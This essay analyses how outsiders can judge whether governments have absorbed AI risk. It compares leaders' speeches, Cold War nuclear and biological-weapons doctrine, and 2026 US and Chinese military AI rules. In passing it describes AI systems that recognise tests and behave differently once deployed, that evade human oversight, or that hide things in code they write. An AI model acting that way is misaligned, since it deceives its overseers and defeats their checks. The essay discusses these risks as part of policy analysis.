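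A speaker who describes how the harm would happen reveals more than one who says that AI "carries risks". A minister who explains that a model may learn to recognise a test, behave well while it lasts, and act differently once people rely on it is expressing a belief about cause and effect, which is relevant to both Haas's test and Levy's causal learning. A speechwriter can copy the explanation from a briefing note, so it counts for more when the minister gives it in reply to an unexpected question.

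A speech is also more informative when the speaker admits that safety measures have drawbacks. Most leaders say that safety and innovation go together, which may be true but commits them to nothing. A minister who says that testing will delay new hospital software by six months, and that a rival may use the time, takes a political risk because the opposition can quote the admission. An admission like this is about as close as a speech comes to showing complex learning.

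It also matters whose systems leaders call dangerous. A leader may describe accurately and in detail what a foreign model could do to the power grid without ever suggesting that a domestic one might do the same.

A leader's call for restraint is better evidence that the state has absorbed AI risk when the audience dislikes the message and the leader needs its goodwill. It is harder to urge restraint on the companies that finance the leader's party, or on generals who want the technology, than on a competitor.

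Leaders may say different things in private than in public. Minutes, letters and recordings are the best check on sincerity, although officials also write memoranda to win arguments or protect themselves. Governments usually keep such records closed for decades, so for AI an observer has to rely on leaks, court filings and memoirs.

These five features overlap. A minister who understands how a model could deceive its testers will probably also realise that domestic models could do it, so finding both is only slightly stronger evidence than finding one.

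### Scoring how a speaker reasons

Political psychologists have tried to measure the reasoning behind speeches more systematically with integrative complexity scoring, which rates the structure of a speaker's reasoning rather than its conclusions. Trained coders score a paragraph from 1 to 7, ideally without knowing who wrote it. They look first for differentiation, meaning that the speaker recognises more than one dimension of a question or more than one reasonable view of it, and then for integration, meaning that the speaker connects them.

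A paragraph arguing that the country must build the fastest AI because the leading country is always safe would score 1. If the speaker added that speed also leaves less time for testing, the score would rise to about 3. It would reach about 5 if the speaker explained how speed and testing interact, for instance by arguing that good tests let a country move faster later. A 7 requires a wider framework that organises several such connections. Even scores are for passages that fall in between.

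In *Integrative complexity of American and Soviet foreign policy rhetoric* (1985), Tetlock scored the complexity of official statements by the two governments from the end of the Second World War into the early 1980s and analysed the scores as a time series. The rhetoric tended to become simpler around military interventions and more complex around agreements, and the two governments' scores tended to move together. If that pattern holds, a falling score might warn of trouble even when the statements sound peaceful.

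Differences in complexity scores between countries may reflect styles of propaganda more than how leaders think. Earlier research had found that Soviet government statements were less complex than American ones. *Bilateral relations between countries and the complexity of newspaper editorials* suggests this may be because Soviet sources wanted to look united and decisive, while Western ones wanted to look as if they had considered every side. It is safer to compare the same leader's speeches of the same kind at different times, though a new speechwriter can still change the score.

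*The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than thirty years of such research, treats integrative complexity as a state that varies with the situation, unlike a person's stable habits of thought. A tired or hurried leader may score lower without having changed any belief. Scores also depend on whose speeches the coders choose. A brief by the University of Maryland (2017) cites a study of Russia's decision to seize Crimea, in which the defence minister's score fell while Vladimir Putin's stayed the same, so scoring only Putin would have missed the change.

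Computers can now score every speech a government publishes. *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* reports that one program could distinguish fourteen classic works of philosophy from the words of political leaders, and from Donald Trump's rhetoric in particular. That is much easier than detecting that a president has changed his mind between two speeches by different speechwriters.

A more basic problem for AI risk is that complexity scores don't measure concern. A minister who says "we will not build this, because nobody knows how to control it" scores close to 1, while one who skilfully balances growth, jobs and energy prices but has never thought about control could score 5.

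### Scoring how a speaker sees the world

Operational code analysis is the study of what leaders believe about the nature of politics. Nathan Leites developed the idea in the early 1950s to study the Soviet Politburo, and Alexander George reorganised it in 1969 around ten questions. Five are philosophical, such as whether politics is essentially harmony or conflict and how much control a leader has over events. The other five are about means, such as how to manage risk and when to act.

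Later researchers turned the questions into numbers by coding verbs. For each verb, a coder notes whether the subject is the speaker's own side or someone else, and whether the action is cooperative, like promising or rewarding, or conflictual, like threatening or punishing. To measure how friendly the speaker thinks the world is, they take the cooperative verbs attributed to others, subtract the conflictual ones and divide by the total:

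friendliness = (cooperative − conflictual) ÷ all verbs attributed to others

Suppose a president's speeches attribute 40 verbs to other actors, 28 of them cooperative and 12 conflictual. The index is the difference, 16, divided by 40, or +0.4. If the next year's speeches have 16 cooperative verbs and 24 conflictual ones, the index falls to −0.2, and the president now describes a mostly hostile world.

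Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young applied this method to Jimmy Carter in 1998 and found a shift towards a more hostile view of politics after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter himself told a television interviewer at the time that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else in his presidency. But the shift could also have been tactical, because Carter was about to ask Americans to accept a grain embargo, and a president who asks for sacrifices has reason to describe the adversary harshly, whatever he believes. Studies comparing John F. Kennedy's public statements with his secretly recorded meetings have had mixed results on whether the two match.

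The method suits diagnostic learning like Carter's because it is designed to detect changes in a leader's opinion of other governments, but it is poorly suited to detecting a fear of losing control of AI. A model that escapes its developers' control is not a political actor, so the coding scheme has no obvious place for it. The index of control is also misleading here because it rises with the share of verbs that the speaker gives to his own side. A leader who keeps repeating "we build, we lead, we win" will appear to believe that he controls events, and the score cannot show whether he has ever considered that the AI he is building might not obey him.

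### Malenkov's warning and retreat

On 12 March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, told an election meeting in Moscow that a new world war fought with modern weapons would end world civilisation. This was a strong statement by most of the five criteria. He included his own country among the victims, although party doctrine held that a world war would destroy capitalism and socialism would survive. Many of the colleagues whose support he needed did not want to hear it.

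A private document also supports Malenkov. Later that March, according to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet bomb project, and several other scientists drafted an article warning that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The minister responsible for the nuclear programme sent it on 1 April to Malenkov, Nikita Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who did not publish it. The article does not prove what Malenkov thought, but it shows that his sentence agreed with what the government's own experts were saying in confidence.

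Within weeks Malenkov took it back. In late April he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that if the other side started a nuclear war, the capitalist system would collapse. At a Central Committee meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev still condemned the March sentence as theoretically mistaken and politically harmful, and Molotov objected that a communist should speak of destroying the bourgeoisie, not civilisation. Malenkov lost his post the following month. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb.

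Malenkov also had political reasons for his warning. He wanted to spend more on consumer goods, and a war that nobody could win was a good argument for spending less on the army. That does not make him insincere, and his critics had political motives too. Khrushchev later told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that when he first learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days, until he decided that they could never be used. If that is true, he helped to bring down a rival for publicly saying something close to what he himself believed. In 1956, after Malenkov's fall, Khrushchev abandoned the doctrine that war with the capitalist powers was inevitable.

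Malenkov's speech of March 1954 reflected his own view, but it was a poor guide to what the Soviet state would do. He probably meant what he said, and his retreat in April revealed the balance of power among his colleagues. So when a leader says something striking, it is worth watching for a few months to see whether other ministers repeat it or the leader has to withdraw it.

### Washington

The Trump administration's early statements on AI emphasized speed. A January 2025 executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building. When the administration published its AI Action Plan in July, Trump said that America had started the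 AI race and was going to win it.

The plan was more careful than the speeches. It said that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which made their behaviour hard to predict, and it recommended research on how to interpret and control them. This passage is about American systems, and it comes close to describing how things could go wrong. But the plan's stated concern was that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake. The aim, as for the officials of the invented Country A, was dependable models that could be used more. Little of this appeared in the administration's summaries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from June, describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" and applies the word "harmful"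 to the Biden administration's AI policies.

The "super intelligence" order of 29 September 2026 changed only the vocabulary. Trump had raised the idea a week earlier at the United Nations, complaining that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. "It's not artificial. It's very powerful," he said on the day of the order, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The passages quoted in DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* justify the new name by citing what the systems can do for science and medicine.

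American agencies' use of "super intelligence" could easily mislead an outsider because, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*, the phrase was already a term of art. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and those who write about loss of control use it constantly. Anyone who tracks official concern by counting such words would record a huge jump in American alarm in the autumn of 2026, although agencies were only following a style rule.

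Marketing adequately explains the switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes it as part of an attempt to repair the technology's poor public image, which voters had made clear in the November midterm elections. Trump claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, would soon make the new term mandatory, but neither the regulator nor the White House immediately gave details. The public seems unconvinced. In a poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super intelligence".

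In his remarks, Trump does sound sincere about one belief, that the technology is powerful. In Knopf's terms this is factual learning, and it does not show what he concludes from that fact.

We may learn more from the legal definition than from the name. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation defining "super intelligence" and to say whether the new definition should replace the old one. The existing statute defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". But in a loss of control, a system pursues something nobody asked for. If the drafters noticed this and changed the phrase, it would be a small sign that someone in the government had thought about the problem. Keeping the phrase would mean little, since most drafters copy old definitions.

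On China, Trump has said different things to different audiences. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In a Fox News interview the same week, he said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. The two remarks are compatible if he means national rules without an international regulator. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, too, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the September order. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety that day, so "moderate" might mean much the same as "voluntary". Still, the Fox remark is slightly better evidence than the speech to foreign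 leaders, because Trump's supporters had heard little from him before about sharing safety rules with Beijing.

### Beijing

Chinese leaders have used the language of control for longer and more steadily. In October 2023 China published a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks and challenges, and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. At the White House in September 2026 he urged Trump to keep AI "under human control", according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and he did so again in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the official account of the Shenzhen meeting, in which Xi called on both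 countries to guard against the safety risks of AI.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "AI *anquan*" can refer to a model that misbehaves, a stolen model, or political content that the party dislikes. *Kekong*, "controllable", is also ambiguous. At the Politburo session Xi wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, but he also called for hardware and software that were "independent and controllable", meaning that foreigners cannot cut off the supply. An English reader who sees "controllable" in a Chinese speech should check whether the speaker fears losing control to AI or to foreigners. The phrase Xi used with Trump, "under human control", is less ambiguous.

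The phrase has been official for three years, so the incidents of 2026 did not produce it, and each repetition adds little evidence of learning. A government that had long worried about losing control of AI would use it, and so would one that had found a respectable way to criticise American haste. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so any agreement to slow down would restrain the United States most.

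Xi's choice of audience supports the more sceptical reading. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, delivered the day he warned Trump, Xi (2026) told Asia-Pacific leaders that the digital economy and AI were "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged the broad application of AI, without mentioning its dangers. The meeting's economic focus explains some of the difference. But the people in China who would have to slow down are companies and provincial governments eager for growth, and warning them would be politically harder for Xi than warning the American president. The Politburo session of 2025 is better evidence than anything he has said to Trump, because its audience was his own officials.

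Beijing did not adopt Washington's new term, "super intelligence", in its own texts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a White House claim in September that both leaders had agreed to use it. Two months later, the official English text of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen still used "artificial intelligence".

### A government that names the danger

British officials have spoken about loss of control more directly than either. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of system sometimes called "super intelligence". He used the phrase as researchers do. He also told people not to lose sleep over it and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

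Sunak left office in July 2024, so his speech, like Malenkov's, leaves open whether the belief outlasted the speaker. There is some evidence that it did in one part of the state. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, used his annual speech on threats to discuss "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said that he was not predicting a Hollywood film, and that AI might never mean anyone harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The danger he described does not require a foreign enemy, or even a hostile machine. Intelligence chiefs have an interest in new threats, because threats justify their budgets, but a chief who only wanted money would have found Russia or China an easier subject. However, McCallum does not decide how fast Britain builds or buys AI, and his speech is not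 evidence of what the ministers who do decide believe.

### Two statements from one summit

The Shenzhen meeting produced two statements that can be compared directly. One is Xi's call to Trump on 19 November. The other is the account of the leaders' talks that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave on CNBC a day later, reported in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the table, 0 means that a statement fails a criterion, 1 that it partly meets it and 2 that it clearly does. The scores are judgements, and another reader might move any of them by one.

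| Criterion | Xi to Trump, 19 November | Bessent on CNBC, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| States how harm would come about | 0: mentions "safety risks" without describing any | 1: a system starts a major military action with no person involved |
| Admits a trade-off | 0 | 0: says the agreement has "nothing to do with competition" |
| Includes his own side's systems | 1: by implication, since the call covers both countries | 1: for military use only |
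| Unwelcome to an audience the speaker needs | 1: Trump resists curbs, but Xi gave up nothing at home | 0: few viewers would object |
| Repeated in private records | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total out of 8 | 2 | 2 |

The totals are the same, but the beliefs behind them may differ. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. There he treats a rival's systems as the danger and speed as the protection. Xi's sentence is consistent with fear of his own country's systems, but it is so general that he could have said it without that fear.

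Bessent's statement is the easier one to check. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers any "major military operation", which would be a much wider promise if both governments meant it. In the reported remarks, he did not say which operations count as major, or whether a person who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved. Officers on both sides would need written orders that answer those questions before the promise could change what they do.

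## Doctrine and operating rules

In his 1956 *Foreign Affairs* article "Atoms, Strategy and Policy", Paul Nitze, a former head of the US State Department's policy planning staff, distinguished two ways people used the word "policy". Declaratory policy is what a government says it will do, in words chosen for their political and psychological effect. Action policy is the set of guidelines that officials expect to follow when something happens. Nitze had in mind the Eisenhower administration's public threat of massive retaliation, which went well beyond what he thought the United States would do in most wars.

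Doctrine and operating rules can differ for decades because different people write them for different readers. A president's staff drafts doctrine for voters, allies and enemies. Officers draft war plans in secret, starting from the last plan and the weapons their predecessors bought. Few people may read both, so few can object when they conflict. Since there has been no nuclear war, no government has had to show which it would follow.

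### Assured destruction and the war plan

Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, came to describe American nuclear strategy as assured destruction, meaning that the United States would deter an attack by keeping enough weapons to ruin the Soviet Union after suffering one. In 1968 he defined "enough" as the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Anyone who took this for the war plan would have expected American missiles to be aimed mainly at cities.

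The American war plan, known as the SIOP, always included many Soviet military targets. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises its declassified official histories. The first version, SIOP-62, had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Its successor, SIOP-63, shaped American planning until the mid-1970s and allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action. The plans consistently included an option to strike Soviet military targets first if intelligence showed that the Soviet Union was about to attack. In January 1974, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger announced that he wanted more options against military targets. American planners had been aiming at Soviet forces all along, and the main novelty was that some of the strikes would be smaller. Many commentators nevertheless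 thought that the United States was turning away from targeting cities.

McNamara used assured destruction largely as a budget tool. It defined how many weapons were enough, which gave him a reason to refuse the air force more, but it did not set officers' targets. In 1983 he wrote that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. If that is right, a spy who stole the war plan would have learned what American forces were preparing to do and still misjudged the defence secretary. Action policy is the better guide to what a state will do, but only indirect evidence of what its leaders believe.

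### What Brezhnev said at Tula

On 18 January 1977, two days before Jimmy Carter became president, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said in a speech in Tula that it was absurd to claim the Soviet Union wanted military superiority so that it could strike first. Many Americans didn't believe him, and their doubts seemed justified because the Soviet Union had several hundred more intercontinental missiles than the United States. That year, the historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet strategists thought the better-prepared country could fight and win a nuclear war.

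As the Soviet Union was falling apart, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed the people who had planned its forces. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which Burr and Savranskaya later published, contains the interviews. According to the interviewees, a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and in 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. One general recalled a 1972 exercise at which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When asked to press a button, Brezhnev trembled and checked with his defence minister that this was only an exercise. So Pipes was probably wrong about what Soviet leaders believed, and Brezhnev probably meant what he said about the danger of war.

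The interviews do not support him on superiority. Soviet planners wanted more land-based missiles than the United States because they thought Washington was trying to keep its lead and preparing a first strike. They also kept the option of striking first if they saw an American attack coming, until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, three years after Tula. American analysts who read the missile count as a plan for victory were partly mistaken. The missile industry had grown so powerful under Brezhnev that it delivered weapons the armed forces had not asked for, and its officials resisted cuts because workers would lose their jobs.

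Soviet analysts made a similar mistake. They saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos had little protection and stood close together, and concluded that such vulnerable missiles must be meant for a first strike. Hardware and plans are evidence of action policy, but an observer still has to guess why a government chose them.

The officers interviewed were remembering events from up to 25 years earlier, and they had an obvious reason to blame the factories. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had mattered so much. But the interviewees agreed on the main point, which no American observer in 1977 could have checked.

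### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Within about two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories that did secret weapons work and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

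In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. The outside world began to learn the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Sverdlovsk deaths had a military cause.

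Suppose, for illustration, that a government that had really given up such weapons would sign with probability 0.95, and one that meant to keep them would sign with probability 0.8, since nobody would inspect it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so an observer who thought it 20 per cent likely that the government had given them up should move to 23 per cent. This treaty was easier for an insincere government to accept than the speech in the earlier example, even though a treaty is a legal obligation and looks far weightier.

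### What to look for in military AI doctrine

In all three cases, outsiders relied on a sentence that did not bind the people who handled the weapons. Rules for a government's own forces are more informative. For example, Burr and Savranskaya report that if NATO troops were about to overrun a Soviet nuclear weapons site, the standing procedure was to destroy the weapons with mines and special devices instead of firing them. American observers could not have seen this procedure. An army that writes such an order accepts that it can be better to destroy a weapon than to lose control of it.

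The equivalent in AI doctrine is a rule that prohibits commanders from using a system under certain conditions. Those conditions must be ones that could arise, because a ban on something nobody wants to build has no effect. Rules that require a test before deployment are also worth looking for, especially if a system could plausibly fail the test for reasons other than a software crash.

Somebody must also be able to enforce the result. In Brezhnev's last years, the bodies that were supposed to decide on Soviet weapons approved whatever the industry's chiefs preferred, so military critics had nobody to appeal to. A useful AI rule names an official who can stop a deployment and doesn't answer to the people waiting for the system.

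Finally, forces that expect a system to go wrong will rehearse switching it off and fighting on without it. Exercises are hard for outsiders to interpret, though. Some analysts who studied East German records of Warsaw Pact exercises saw plans for a nuclear first strike, while Hines and his colleagues thought the exercises showed strikes intended to forestall a NATO attack.

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

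The United States has had a public rule on autonomous weapons since 2012. The rule, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets on its own. According to a passage published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon wanted the rule to reduce "unintended engagements", whose possible causes include coding errors, malfunctions, lost communications, enemy cyberattacks and misunderstandings between people and machines.

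This is a strong text by the standard applied to speeches above. It explains how American weapons might fail, and the Pentagon wrote it without a disaster forcing it to. But the list covers only malfunctions and enemy interference. It omits the danger of a system that works well but pursues something its operators did not ask for.

The Department of Defense reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase it does not define. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding (AGORA, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*). In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the procedures are meant to ensure that weapons function as intended,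 stay within a defined area, allow operators to terminate an engagement, and resist manipulation by an enemy.

The directive requires tests and names responsible officials, but it forbids few uses. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Officials can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. A provision in AGORA's collection of AI laws and bills would require the defence secretary to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give the reason for it.

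On 5 June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year afterwards. The Pentagon had published no new version by the beginning of December, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. The directive had never before been on a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Yearly reviews could keep the rule up to date with a fast-moving technology, but they also mean that reassuring wording can be relied on for only about a year.

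### Speed as the first priority

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that told the armed forces to become "AI-first". It also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning a mismatch between what a system does and what people want from it. Few official texts from any government state this trade-off so plainly. Hegseth had evidently heard of the danger and ranked it below delay, as American officials may have done when they deployed multiple-warhead missiles in 1970. An observer can therefore learn more about his priorities from this sentence than from a long list of principles for responsible use.

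The strategy also changed contract terms. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reports that Hegseth instructed the department on 9 January to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. An appeals court later upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range delivery drones* (2026).

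Trump's June memorandum made a similar principle general, requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The rule has a good military reason, since a commander cannot plan around a weapon that a supplier might switch off in the middle of a war. It doesn't prove indifference to safety, but it removes one of the parties that could have stopped a misbehaving system, and the remaining ones all answer to the president.

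Other parts of the memorandum point towards caution. Agencies must use systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must prioritise research on these qualities. The drafters defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which suggests that they did not trust AI completely. But their definition of the incidents that agencies must prepare for mentions degraded performance, lost data, malfunctions and attacks, and omits cases where a system does something unauthorised very well.

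The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its accompanying guidance. The Small Wars Journal commentary *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, judged it more harshly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Trump also ordered a classified annex, so the public cannot see all of the replacement policy. The annex could contain stricter limits than Biden's or none at all.

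In September Hegseth shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish each weapon review within ten days of getting the information they need, and a service may not repeat another's safety review unless something material has changed. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Refusing a request therefore takes more work than approving one, so officials will probably refuse less over time, even if no safety rule changes. But drone defence is urgent and mostly protects soldiers, so the memo is a weak guide to how the Pentagon would treat other weapons.

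Some rules have loosened, but since 8 September the Pentagon has required its programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must approve any AI-written change to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes these requirements in detail. Because they bind the department's own staff and slow their work, they are better evidence of concern than most strategy documents. The requirements would catch ordinary bugs and might also catch code in which a model had hidden something, but the drafters may have been thinking only of bugs.

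A government can weaken its prohibitions on AI without removing them. The revised directive at Homeland Security, a civilian department, still lists forbidden uses, but the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. An outsider who compared only the lists of forbidden uses would find little change. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that waivers require no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* adds that the officer must document the reasons for a waiver.

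Congress may write firmer rules. Liang describes a defence bill, approved by a Senate committee in June, that would put the weapon reviews into law, require a way to intervene in or terminate a system's action, and set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register would record the events that the president's definition of an incident leaves out. The House committee's version was less specific, and Liang thought the Senate text was uncertain to become law.

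### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the one-sentence agreement, and neither has withdrawn it. It is a political statement, so a successor can abandon it without breaking any law, and it provides for no inspections and defines no terms.

The United States also put the commitment into domestic rules. A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance, which appears to have cancelled that prohibition. The principle survives in the defence authorisation act for 2025, in which Congress declared that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying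 out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's bill would turn this declaration into a ban on using AI to decide on a launch. The bill does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

Both sides still stand by the 2024 statement, and the agreement that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would extend it. But the statement covers less than it seems to. A president could comply with it by making the decision personally, even if an AI system had interpreted the radar data, estimated the number of incoming missiles and ranked the possible replies. The people involved would have only minutes, so their control could amount to accepting the system's account of what was happening.

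Soviet engineers worked on a system, often called Dead Hand, that would launch the country's remaining missiles without human control if sensors detected the light, shock or radiation of a nuclear attack. General Andrian Danilevich told Pentagon interviewers that the Soviets had judged an automatic version too dangerous and unreliable and had stopped developing it. Several of his former colleagues said the Soviets had deployed it and would have activated it in a crisis. Since officials from the same military establishment disagreed about this even after the Cold War, a foreign government has little hope of confirming by observation that a state is keeping the Lima promise of human control.

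### Chinese texts

Chinese diplomats have supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018, which is further than the United States has gone, but they define these weapons narrowly. Their paper for that year's United Nations talks on conventional weapons lists five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started acting and that it can evolve in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. Under this definition, the ban would not cover an armed drone that chooses its own targets, as long as an officer can recall it.

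The American definition is much broader, but it triggers a review rather than a prohibition. China would therefore look more cautious than the United States in a count of prohibitions, but less cautious in a count of the weapons each rule covers. China's later papers extend the principle. A December 2021 position paper asks states to keep relevant weapon systems under human control, which matches what Xi has said to Trump.

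Another explanation for the Chinese army's interest in control is that the Communist Party has always insisted that it commands the army. A party that worries about disobedient officers will also dislike machines that don't follow orders, so it would demand human control whether or not it had thought about how an AI system might deceive its users. The demand still restrains the army if officers obey it, but it shows little about what Chinese leaders have learned from AI itself.

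Most of the documents that govern Chinese soldiers are not public. Xi signed regulations on testing military equipment that took effect in March 2022, but state media announced them without releasing the full text. Outsiders can't tell whether AI systems get special tests, who may halt a project, or whether units practise for failures. The public 2019 defence white paper presents intelligent warfare as the coming form of war, which is a statement about the need to compete.

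China's civil rules are easier to interpret. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public and could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Testers mostly ask the model questions and check whether it produces forbidden content. The rules do not apply to systems that a laboratory or company uses without offering them to the public, so a dangerous model could be used internally without this check.

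Chinese officials have named loss of control more directly in a nonbinding document. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards body issued in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. In China, new principles in voluntary frameworks often become requirements later. A clearer sign that the state has absorbed the risk would be a binding rule requiring developers to test for loss of control before they use a model internally.

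### What an outsider can check

| Rule | Standing in early December 2026 | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | The 2023 text, with a rewrite overdue | The wording, but not which weapons passed or skipped review |
| Biden's national security memorandum on AI | Cancelled in June | The cancellation, but not the classified annex to its replacement |
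| Suppliers' own limits on military use | Loosened by "any lawful use" terms | Some of it, when a supplier objects in public |
| Approval of counter-drone weapons | Faster, with fewer repeat reviews | The procedure, but not how often officials refuse |
| Pentagon rule on AI-written code | In force since September | The wording, with compliance left to auditors |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use | Still standing, not legally binding | The wording only |
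| Chinese regulations on testing military equipment | In force since 2022 | That they exist |
| Chinese rules on public generative AI | In force since 2023 | The wording, and which services have registered |

Even in the United States, the facts that would show whether a rule works are mostly secret. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons had gone through the directive's review, a spokesperson refused to comment on any particular system. DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Pentagon still disclosed little about how it applied the directive.

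Auditors can check whether an agency follows its own doctrine. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Most of the teams had taken at least some first steps, several projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to represent the rest. Even so, the three officials' answers are better evidence of Pentagon practice than the principle that calls for continuous monitoring.

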